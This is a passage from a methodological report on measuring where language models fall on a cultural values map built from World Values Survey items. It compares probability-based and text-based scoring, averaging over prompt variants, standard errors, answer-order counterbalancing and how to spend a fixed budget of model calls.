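| Stated distribution | Asks the model to write a percentage for each option | A percentage for each option |

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, give formulas for three of these. For sampled answers, the probability of option i is its share of the N replies:

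pᵢ = nᵢ / N

For the first token, the starting point is the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher keeps only the logits l of the valid options and normalises them:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

This amounts to dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options. For whole options, Shen and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model per token. If an option has T tokens with probabilities q₁ to q_T, then

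perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T)^(−1/T)

pᵢ = (1 / perplexityᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 / perplexityⱼ)

Any of these distributions gives an expected score, which can fall between two options just as a national average can:

expected score = Σ k × p_k

Suppose that after the happiness question the model's first token is "1" (very happy) with probability 0.40, "2" with 0.36, "3" with 0.04 and "4" with 0.0001. The remaining 0.20 or so goes to words that begin a refusal. Greedy decoding gives 1. Normalising over the four options gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for the first three and almost nothing for the fourth, so the expected score is 1.55.

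If each option is also four tokens long and the model gives the words a probability of 1 once it has the number, the inverse perplexity of the whole option is the fourth root of the number's probability. This brings the options' scores much closer together.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 1.00 |
| First-token probabilities | 1.55 |
| Ten samples, dropping refusals | 1.55 on average, with a standard error of about 0.2 |
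| Ten samples, splitting each refusal equally among the options | 1.74 on average |
| Whole-option probabilities | 1.93 |

Shen and colleagues split unreadable replies equally among the answer options, which pulls the score toward the middle of the scale. If one step on the happiness item equals about two map units, as estimated earlier, the highest and lowest scores here are nearly two units apart. The table has no row for reasoning or stated distributions because those methods put different text before the score, so these probabilities can't predict their results.

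Small samples can also miss rarer answers. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a probability of 10 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. This is partly because a temperature below 1 makes rare options even rarer. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59 per cent.

### What probabilities remove and what they leave

Reading the probabilities removes seed noise and parsing errors, because nothing is drawn at random and there is no reply to parse. It also softens sudden jumps in the measured answer. If reversing the list moved the normalised probabilities in the example from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.44 and 0.51, the greedy answer would change from 1 to 2, but the expected score would rise only from 1.55 to 1.61.

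Order, labels and wording still affect the answers, because they change the probabilities themselves. Shen and colleagues measured these effects on 206 WVS questions with ten open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three prompt templates: a plain instruction, one that began the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one that included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the letters attached to the options and replaced letters with numbers. For each change, they recorded how often the most probable option differed (the mismatch rate) and how far the whole distribution moved.

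Whole-option scoring was the most stable of the three methods compared. In every model, changing the template shifted its distributions less than those of the other methods, and its mismatch rate was lower for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. But all three methods had considerable mismatch rates, and the effects of order and labels were still significant after averaging over the templates. Larger models were more stable with all three methods.

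The formula may partly explain the smaller shifts in the distributions. For four-token options in which only the first token is uncertain, it reduces odds of 81 to 1 between two options to 3 to 1, and flatter distributions can shift less. Shen and colleagues note that a rule giving every option equal probability would be perfectly robust but meaningless. Flattening can't explain the lower mismatch rates as easily, because taking the same root of every probability doesn't change which option is most probable.

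They therefore checked whether the scores were informative. With one exception, naming a country in the prompt moved the distributions toward that country's survey answers under all three methods, and first-token scoring usually showed the largest gain. The scores poorly predicted how the same models rated actions in everyday scenarios, such as taking in elderly parents, with most correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Even the steadiest method is therefore a weak guide to how a model would respond outside the questionnaire.

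### Faults of first-token scoring

The option letter that a model rates most probable as its first token may not match the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *My Answer is C*. They asked six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 American opinion questions, each ten times with the options shuffled. The two answers differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Many of the mismatches came from refusals, and others from replies that opened with a word such as "Sure".

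A formatting example in the prompt can also bias the first token towards the letter it shows. When the example ended in "Answer: C", first-token scoring gave C about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32.1 per cent when the prompt told it to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread much more evenly across the options.

Written answers were also more consistent across the shuffled lists in five of the six models. The smallest Llama 2 model showed one of the largest differences, but it refused about half the questions, and a model that refuses every time counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (2024) also argued that written answers are more robust, but Shen and colleagues found that neither written answers nor first tokens were consistently more robust on values questions. Current models probably follow formatting instructions better than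 Llama 2 did, which would bring their first tokens closer to their written answers.

Researchers can also look up the wrong token. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as separate tokens, and some, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that just switching between the two versions could change the chosen option more than half the time, so they counted both.

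A related fault affects the three map items with ten-point scales. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) notes that token probabilities work only if some token identifies each option uniquely. Some models store "10" as a single token, but others split it into "1" and "0". For those models, the probability of "1" as the first token combines the probabilities of answering 1 and 10, the opposite ends of the scale.

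Suppose such a model answers 10 with probability 0.6, 8 with 0.3 and 1 with 0.1. Its expected score is 8.5, but reading only the first token gives 0.7 on "1" and 0.3 on "8", for an expected score of 3.1. On the homosexuality item, with the rough weights used earlier, that error would move the model about 1.3 map units toward survival values. A model that always answers 10, as several did on this item, would appear to always answer 1.

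The remedy is to read one token further:

P(10) = P("1") × P("0" after "1")

P(1) = P("1") − P(10)

Inverse perplexity would be a poor choice for a scale that includes 10. It takes the square root of the probability of a two-token "10" but not of a one-token "8", so a 4 per cent chance of 10 would count as 20 per cent before normalising. Labelling the options with letters avoids this problem but may introduce a bias towards particular letters.

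### Probabilities from a model that would refuse

In the happiness example, a fifth of the probability was on a refusal. Suppose it were nine-tenths, with 0.05 on "1", 0.045 on "2" and 0.005 on "3". After normalising, the options would still have 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the score would still be 1.55, even though the model would decline nine times out of ten.

One defence of this score is that it approximates the result of sampling repeatedly and discarding the refusals. But the answers that remain after discarding refusals may differ from those the model would have given had it not refused, and the score would share this weakness.

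When the options have very little probability, it's also less clear that their tokens begin an answer. An "A" could begin "A difficult question". Wang and colleagues report that the smallest Llama 2 model, in its written responses, refused to answer any of the moral-scenario questions in a standard exam, but first-token scoring still recorded a choice for each.

The normalised score is therefore better evidence of how a model would answer if it could not refuse than of how it does answer. Studies could show the difference by reporting the total probability of the options alongside the score. That total is 0.80 in the first version of the example and 0.10 in the second. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by including "Refused" among the scored options, but their method misses refusals that a model would write in its own words.

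### Which hosted models expose probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all six methods. Companies that host models decide which settings and outputs to offer, and several have recently withdrawn the ones these methods need.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* lists the log-probability setting as ignored for Claude. A newer Chinese version of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, so greedy decoding is also unavailable for them. Nguyen and Ahmad could query Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, but researchers cannot repeat that design on the newer Claude models.

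Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). By 2026, users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* were reporting that the feature had stopped working. In another thread on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

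For OpenAI's models, the evidence on access to log-probabilities comes mostly from developers' posts on the company's forum. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes a GPT-5 series error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got them by switching reasoning off, but not when also enforcing a fixed output format. *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows an older model, GPT-4.1 nano, returning the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for a ten-point scale unless an option is too improbable to be among them.

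Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer even where it is available. Didenko and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The texts differed because of how servers process requests in batches, and the differences disappeared once the lab corrected for this. A one-token answer has much less room to vary than a long text, but it could still change between runs when two options have nearly equal probability.

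For most recent hosted models, this leaves sampled answers, with or without reasoning, and stated distributions. Whole-option scoring was the most stable method in Shen and colleagues' comparison, but it is unavailable for many of the models that people most want to place on the map.

### Greedy, sampled and reasoned answers

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much the choice between these text-based methods matters. He put 143 WVS questions to four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared greedy with sampled answers and bare numbers with numbers given after a step-by-step justification. The table gives the mean squared difference between each model's answers in English and the American averages, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

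| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoned, greedy | Reasoned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, the United States is 0.009 from the United Kingdom and 0.046 from Iran. With reasoned answers and greedy decoding, Mistral is four times as far from the United States as Iran is. When the reasoned answers are sampled instead, it is less than half as far as Iran. Its typical error, the square root of this distance, falls from 43 to 15 per cent of the scale. A paper that used only one setting could describe Mistral as far from American values or fairly close to them, depending on the setting.

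Sampling reduced the distance in all eight comparisons in the table, partly because it averages several answers, whereas a greedy answer is a single whole number. National averages are rarely at an end of the scale, so if half of a model's runs return 1 and half return 10, the average of 5.5 will usually be closer to the human average than either answer, although no run gave an answer near 5.5. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the individual sampled answers are more American.

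When Libovický sampled answers, reasoning helped three of the four models but more than doubled EuroLLM's distance. With greedy decoding, it helped two models and made the other two much worse. He recommends combining reasoning with at least 100 samples, which fits Mistral best. His estimates of squared distance needed about 100 samples to stabilize, while many earlier studies used between one and ten.

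Libovický also asked whether a model's answers go together in the way people's do. For people, he calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across respondents. For models, he treated each run of the full questionnaire as one respondent. This gives a table of correlations C for each, and the self-correlation distance is the overall size of the difference between them:

distance = ‖C(model) − C(human)‖

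where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The published values must involve some further scaling, because the correlations of 143 questions with themselves would alone bring the size of a full table to about 12, and his largest is 3.33.

Mistral's reasoned and sampled answers were the closest to the American averages, but the correlations between them were a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern. The six countries in the study are only 0.64 to 0.95 from one another. Mistral's correlations were also stronger overall than those of Americans (2.80 against 1.66). Llama 3 was further from the American averages but closer to the American pattern of correlations, at a distance of 1.29.

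This matters for the map because each axis combines answers that are assumed to be correlated. But some of the extra correlation may come from the procedure. Each run was a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. With 100 runs, two unrelated questions would also show a correlation of around 0.1 in either direction by chance, compared with about 0.02 with thousands of respondents. The measure also can't be used for a model that gives the same answers in every run, because correlation is undefined when answers don't vary.

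### Asking for the whole distribution

Asking a model to state a distribution can be more accurate than reading its first-token probabilities, even though it looks like the least direct method. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The models' first-token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the odds they had been given, but the models got close to those odds when they wrote out 30 flips or gave the percentages.

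The same team asked models to reproduce how groups of people had answered opinion questions or rated books. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the real one. GPT-4's error was 0.550 with log-probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Guessing that every option was equally popular gave an error of 0.363, which is lower than GPT-4's error with log-probabilities.

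GPT-4's main problem was overconfidence. Rescaling its log-probabilities to make them less extreme cut the error to 0.273, though the same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B (0.495 to 0.469). Probability concentrated on one option describes a divided population poorly, but it may fairly describe a single respondent with a firm opinion. The result is therefore evidence against using log-probabilities to estimate what people think, but much weaker evidence against using them to record the model's own answer.

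Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used percentages stated by the models for 144 WVS questions because log-probabilities are poorly calibrated and many hosted models don't provide them. Daryani and colleagues, citing a later version of the study, note that the distributions stated before and after changes to the prompt correlated above 0.96. A correlation that high makes erratic answers unlikely, but it would not reveal a uniform shift toward one end of the scale.

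In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to state how adults' answers to the map's ten items would be distributed in each of 40 countries. They averaged ten stated distributions per question and converted them to expected scores. For post-materialism, the models gave a probability to each ordered pair of national goals, and the team scored these probabilities with the usual index.

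| Model | Average distance from a country's latest surveyed position |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 |

Errors ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. The average country is 0.40 from the centre of this version of the map, so the placements are fairly accurate. On average, every model except Gemini placed countries too far toward self-expression. The models also tended to describe societies as they were a few years earlier. Across the 36 countries that had moved noticeably, the survey wave closest to Gemini's placement was on average 4.5 years older than the latest wave, and the wave closest to Claude's was 7.0 years older.

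In Daryani and colleagues' study, naming the country reduced the distance by 61 to 71 per cent, depending on the model. In Tao and colleagues' study, which used greedy answers, the reduction for GPT-4o was 35 per cent. Stated distributions may explain part of the difference because they allow averages between whole numbers, but the models are also about two years newer and the sets of countries differ. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again, so their distances describe only the distributions the models eventually gave.

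### Why the comparisons disagree

Ahnert and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eight methods on ten open-weight models with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Each model received a real respondent's profile and predicted that person's answer. The table shows how much seven methods improved on ordinary first-token probabilities, measured in standard deviations. Agreement across formats means that a model gave the same answer when the options were reversed or when letters replaced the full text of the options.

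| Method | Match to individuals | Agreement across formats | Match to subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token, valid options only | 0.75 | 0.46 | −0.03 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Written choice, valid options only | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, then a choice | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Stated distribution | 1.44 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| Free answer, classified afterwards | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
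| Free answer, turned into a distribution | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

Stated distributions came closest to how subgroups had answered, but free answers that the model classified afterwards were the most stable. The stability figures are based only on the most probable option, so they may understate how stable stated distributions are. For example, a shift from 51 and 49 per cent to 49 and 51 changes the most probable option, although the distribution is nearly the same.

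Ahnert and colleagues advise against token probabilities, while Shen and colleagues found a probability-based method the most robust. The two results are compatible. Shen and colleagues judged methods by their stability and did not test stated distributions. Their most stable method was whole-option scoring, which Ahnert and colleagues did not test.

Libovický recommends reasoning, but Ahnert and colleagues found that it brought no consistent gain and sometimes made matches to subgroups worse. This disagreement is harder to explain, because both judged reasoning by closeness to human data. Their tasks differed in that Libovický's models had no profile to work from and answered about "human life" in general. His results for EuroLLM also suggest that the benefit depends on the model.

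Closeness to human survey data is a sensible test when a model is estimating what a particular population thinks. It doesn't work for a model's own views, because a model with unusual values should be placed far from every country, and a method that moved it closer would be wrong. Daryani and colleagues could check their placements because each named country has a surveyed position. When a model answers as "an average human being", with no country named, there is no agreed position to check against, so the main evidence available is whether its answers stay stable when the prompt changes.

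## Averaging over prompt variants

When a model's answers change with the prompt, the usual remedy is to ask each question in several versions and average the answers. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten descriptions of the respondent, and Liu and colleagues took the mean over eight prompt formats as a model's final answer. How much this helps depends on both the number of prompts and how they differ from one another.

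### More variants or more runs

Suppose a researcher writes k prompt variants and runs each of them n times. If the variants are independent draws from all the prompts the researcher might have used, then

variance of the mean = prompt variance / k + seed variance / (k × n)

Each variance is the square of the corresponding standard deviation. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between this average and the one that unlimited variants and runs would give. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the researcher uses a single prompt, the first term stays at its full size no matter how many times they run that prompt.

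*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of this formula, with terms for test items, temperatures and AI judges. Most evaluations sample their items from a larger pool, so a different sample would give a different score. The map always uses the same ten items, so it needs no term for them.

GPT-4o's answers on post-materialism illustrate the formula. Nguyen and Ahmad report a seed noise of 0.42, a prompt noise of 1.14 and a between-model spread of 0.67. The prompt noise probably includes the seed noise, and removing it leaves √(1.14² − 0.42²) ≈ 1.06 for the prompts alone. The table shows four ways of dividing 30 calls to the model, with results calculated from these published figures rather than reported by Nguyen and Ahmad.

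| Variants × runs of each | Standard error | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 × 10 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 10 × 3 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 30 × 1 | 0.21 | 0.91 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines the generalizability coefficient as the signal's share of the total variance. Here it is 0.67² / (0.67² + standard error²), which assumes that every model is as noisy as GPT-4o.

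Running each of 30 prompts once reduces the error to less than a third of the spread between models, whereas running one prompt 30 times leaves the error larger than that spread. Running all 30 prompts ten times each (300 calls) would lower the error only from 0.208 to 0.195. The absolute numbers also depend on how this item is coded, which is uncertain.

### When thirty variants count as three

The standard error of 0.21 is also correct only if the 30 variants are independent. They aren't, because they combine only three tones with ten descriptions. If GPT-4o's answers depended only on the tone, all ten variants with the same tone would get the same answer, and the study would contain only three independent observations. The standard error would then be 1.14 / √3, or about 0.66, which is almost the same as the between-model spread of 0.67, so the advantage of averaging would be gone. Three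 tones are also too few to estimate well how much tones vary, and the usual correction for this raises the standard error to about 0.8.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between tones, the standard error is roughly

√(1.14² / 30 × (1 + 9ρ))

| Share of variance between tones | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
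| 1 | 0.66 |

The error rises by nearly 40 per cent even when only a tenth of the variance is between tones. Nguyen and Ahmad do not report how the variance splits for individual items, so readers can't tell which row applies to GPT-4o.

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect, and it also applies to repeated runs. In Didenko and colleagues' benchmark, the 30 or more runs of each scenario at temperature 0 were so alike that, for the median model, thousands of replies held about as much information as 227 independent ones, or roughly one per scenario.

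Another option is to average over the descriptions within each tone and report three positions per model, one for each tone. Messing distinguishes factors that a researcher samples from a wide range, such as paraphrases, from those the researcher chooses deliberately, such as the model. Tone arguably belongs in the second group.

### From ten errors to a region on the map

Errors on the items carry over to the map through the weights in the projection. If the errors on different items are independent,

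SE(y)² = 1.61² × Σ (wᵢ × SEᵢ / sᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the item's weight, SEᵢ its standard error and sᵢ the standard deviation used to standardise it. The horizontal axis has the same formula with its own weights and 1.81 in place of 1.61.

Gemma2-2B is a convenient example because it answered every item under all 30 instructions. The next table uses the model's published prompt noise, the rough weights from earlier, and illustrative spreads between countries.

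| Item | Prompt noise | Assumed spread between countries | Resulting noise in y (map units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 1.52 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Justifiability of abortion | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Respect for authority | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| National pride | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| Autonomy | 0.00 | any | 0.00 |
| All five combined | | | 0.71 |

Prompt noise, measured in points, is largest on the God item, but national pride accounts for over 60 per cent of the variance in y because countries differ so little on it. The combined noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging over 30 independent variants gives a standard error of 0.13 and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.25 map units. If the variants are so correlated that they are equivalent to only three independent ones, the standard error is 0.41.

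The errors on different items may not be independent either. A blunt instruction might make a model answer more secularly on God, abortion and pride at once. If all the errors moved y in the same direction together, the combined noise would be 1.28 instead of 0.71. It is therefore safer to compute a complete ten-item position for each variant and measure how the positions scatter. The 95 per cent confidence region for the average position p̄ is then an ellipse containing every point p for which

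(p − p̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − p̄) ≤ c / k

S is the covariance matrix of the k positions, which measures how much they vary along each axis and how much their two coordinates vary together. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, the constant c is 6.9 for 30 variants, 10.0 for ten and 798 for three. For the same scatter, a region based on three independent prompts is about 16 times as wide as one based on ten. Three tones alone are too few for a useful region, although they can show that a problem exists.

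Nguyen and Ahmad call a position without a confidence region misleading, but their own table of positions gives only averages. They also plot results from ten seeds for each open-weight model, but these all use a single prompt, so the plots don't show how much positions vary between prompts. That variation is usually the most important to report with an average over prompt variants.

An interval that leaves out prompt noise becomes less reliable as data accumulate, because it narrows around the result for one prompt. Messing showed this with AI judges scoring matches between chatbots. The usual 95 per cent interval from one judge and one prompt performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time.

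### What an average leaves in place

Averaging removes only the effects that differ between variants. All 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts present the answers in the same order with the same labels. If that presentation makes a model's happiness answers 0.3 points too high under every prompt, the average will also be 0.3 points too high, however many variants are used. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson found that paraphrasing the questions did not correct for the models' preferences for particular answer words. Her benchmark therefore has a third version, which averages over paraphrases and then adjusts the probabilities for those preferences.

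The average also depends on which variants the researcher includes. Two-thirds of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts are friendly or blunt, and both tones moved models toward more secular answers on average. The blunt tone alone raised y by 0.51, so averaging over all 30 prompts would typically put a model at least 0.17 units higher than the standard tone does. A set with fewer blunt prompts would give a lower y. Neither set is a random sample, because nobody has a list of all reasonable survey prompts.

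A single unsuitable variant can greatly inflate the measured effect of prompts. Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with four prompts. Accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent, and prompt effects made up 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70 per cent. Messing excluded that prompt under a rule that all variants must keep the task and answer format the same. By that rule, blunt and friendly instructions are acceptable only if they don't change whose opinion the model gives, and it is uncertain whether they do.

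Some researchers prefer to show how the result depends on the prompt. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh list defensible combinations of persona, framing, temperature and other settings, and run them all. They did this with six models and three questions from the 2024 American election survey. Readers can then see whether a conclusion holds under most of the combinations or only a few, though the researchers still decide which combinations count as defensible.

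An average can also be an answer the model never gave. If a model rates the importance of God as 1 under 15 prompts and 10 under the other 15, its mean is 5.5 with a standard error of about 0.8, so it looks like a moderate model measured fairly precisely. Real answers can split almost this widely. AceGPT-7B's nine answers on abortion had a standard deviation of 3.97, so the lowest and highest were at least eight points apart on a scale from 1 to 10.

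Didenko and colleagues found the same problem in earlier work, where YandexGPT and GigaChat gave individualist answers in some scenarios and collectivist answers in others. They warn that a mean can make a model look moderate when its answers vary widely. A national average also hides disagreement, but the extreme answers come from different people. When a model's answers split between 1 and 10, it usually means that the answer depends on the prompt, so researchers should report the full set of answers along with the mean.

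### Counterbalancing the answer order

Counterbalancing averages a model's answers over the usual and reversed lists of options, which cancels some biases exactly. Each row of the table describes a hypothetical model answering on a four-point scale. The options keep their original numbers when the list is reversed, so 4 comes last in the usual list and 1 comes last in the reversed one.

| Influence of the list | Answer without it | Usual list | Reversed list | Average |
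|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the answer 0.4 points toward the last option | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| The same, but the scale has no room below 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Replaces one answer in five with the label "1" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Replaces every answer with the last option | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Averaging cancels only the first bias. In the second row, the answer is already at the end of the scale, so the bias can move it in only one direction. This matters for models that give the top rating on homosexuality every time. In the third row, the bias is toward a label, and reversing the list doesn't change which option has that label. Numbering the options both ways as well, for four versions in total, brings the average to 2.1. A small error remains because the bias still replaces some answers, and the replacements average to the midpoint of the scale.

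The answers of the model in the last row don't depend on the question at all, yet they average a plausible 2.5. Didenko and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model's choice changes when the options are swapped. When this rate is high, the average is weak evidence of the model's views, even though averaging has cancelled the order bias.

Reversing the list is only a partial solution when there are more than two options. With four, for example, the second and third never appear at the top or bottom. Rotating a four-option list puts every option in every position with four versions, and using every possible order takes 24. But rotation produces scales that run "quite happy, not very happy, not at all happy, very happy", which is confusing. For the map's rating scales, the usual and reversed orders are probably the only sensible ones.

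Didenko and colleagues' benchmark shows the risk of presenting options in a fixed order. Their software could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them, so a model that simply preferred second options would score as secular and emancipative. They had tried both orders in a pilot and found no substantial effect, but the records omit the number of scenarios, the models tested and the size of the effects. Running each scenario once in each order would have tested for this bias directly, with a fifteenth of the calls that most models received.

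In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, the study behind Columbia Business School's figures on order bias, Brucks and Toubia tested every combination of order, labels, framing and requests for justification. Didenko and colleagues describe one design with 32 prompt forms, in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 91.67 per cent of the time. The bias remained when the model was told that the order was random, and only averaging over all 32 forms removed it.

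Averaging over the 32 forms works better than averaging over 32 arbitrary paraphrases would, because each version of a feature appears equally often, so the feature's average effect cancels. But the models were judging similarity, not answering questions about values. And if GPT-4 chose by position nine times out of ten, the balanced average contains very little information about similarity.

### Spending a fixed number of calls

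Most studies of how to divide a fixed number of model calls between repeats and prompt variants concern tasks other than values, but repeats soon stop helping in all of them. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Didenko and colleagues report results for six judgements with the replies in one order and for six split between both orders.

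| Judge | Agreement, one order (%) | Agreement, both orders (%) | Cost of each (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 62.5 | 6.38 |
| ChatGPT | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.34 |

The gains are small, but they cost nothing extra.

Didenko and colleagues also cite an analysis by Żatuchin of what chatbots say about brands, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised the generalizability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. By the variance formula, those figures imply that five repeats would already give about 0.362 and unlimited repeats 0.366. The coefficient could change considerably with the choice of languages. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) fitted a model to 12,933 chatbot answers about brands in eight languages. The query language accounted for 26.5 per cent of the variance, but for only 5.1 per cent once he left out the English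 answers. The diminishing return from repeats is more secure, since it follows from the formula. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

The benefit of repeats is similarly limited in tests of computer code. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same task. By the design effect formula, ten runs of one task give only about as much information as 1.0 to 1.6 independent observations.

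Messing's exam experiment is the closest to the map's situation. Spending the budget on three runs of each question under one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned design, which added new questions first and, when those ran out, new prompts. The map uses only ten questions, so additional calls should go to new prompts almost from the start.

In Messing's safety ratings, by contrast, most of the variance came from the choice of AI judge and less than 0.5 per cent came from prompt wording. Using three prompts and three judges without repeats cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the original cost. The best way to divide a budget among prompts, judges and repeats depends on which of them adds the most noise, and Messing recommends a small pilot to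 find out.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which reduces the number of model calls needed to test many prompt variants. It runs each prompt on only some of the questions and uses a statistical model to estimate the remaining results. On standard performance benchmarks, it estimated the distribution of scores across hundreds of prompts with about as many calls as two to four single-prompt evaluations.

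This would save little compute on the map. Its ten items give a statistical model few answers to learn from, and asking all ten in 100 prompt variants takes only 1,000 very short replies.

Researchers can also choose how many responses to collect based on the precision they need. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests, for example, repeating a prompt until the 95 per cent interval is within 0.2 points of the mean on a five-point scale. For GPT-4o on post-materialism, reaching that margin would take about 17 runs of one prompt but about 125 independent variants. A researcher who applied the rule only to repeated runs would stop long before the average across variants was that precise. The workflow avoids this by including a separate check with reworded prompts.

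### Dropping items or fixing the prompt

Excluding items with an NSR above 1, as Nguyen and Ahmad recommend, keeps the noisiest answers out of the conclusions and needs no new data. But it removes different items from different models. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Yi-6B would each lose more than half their items, and Yi-6B would keep only respect for authority. Their positions would no longer measure the same thing as those of other models or countries.

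Using the same items for every model doesn't solve the problem. Each of the ten items has an NSR above 1 for at least three of the twelve models, so keeping only the items that pass for all of them would leave none.

The rule also discards answers that averaging could make usable, such as GPT-4o's on post-materialism. An exclusion rule for averaged positions should use the standard error of the average, accounting for the tones, instead of the noise in one reply.

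Fixing the prompt in advance, which Nguyen and Ahmad also recommend, requires no extra calls and prevents researchers from trying several prompts and publishing the most striking result. If a model's vertical position varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.71, as in the Gemma2-2B example, a researcher who picks the most secular of ten independent prompts will, on average, report a position about 1.1 map units above the mean.

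Using one fixed prompt hides the variance between prompts without reducing it. It also doesn't reliably make models comparable, because the same change of tone shifts some models' answers much more than others'. The chosen prompt may also produce an atypical answer from a particular model, as the standard "average human being" prompt probably did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on homosexuality.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by fixing a balanced set of variants in advance. Ten descriptions, two answer orders and two ways of labelling the options make 40 variants, or 400 calls per model for the ten items. Repeating the set in a blunt tone would double the number of calls and give a second position to report beside the first. Researchers should also publish how many variants produced an answer to each item, since the average covers only the prompts that the model answered.

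## Whether placements repeat across studies and question formats

Averaging over prompts makes a model's position steadier within one study, but it can't show whether another team using a different prompt or kind of question would put the model in the same place. Several studies now overlap enough for a rough check, although they have few models in common and often ask different questions.

### Three sets of positions on the map

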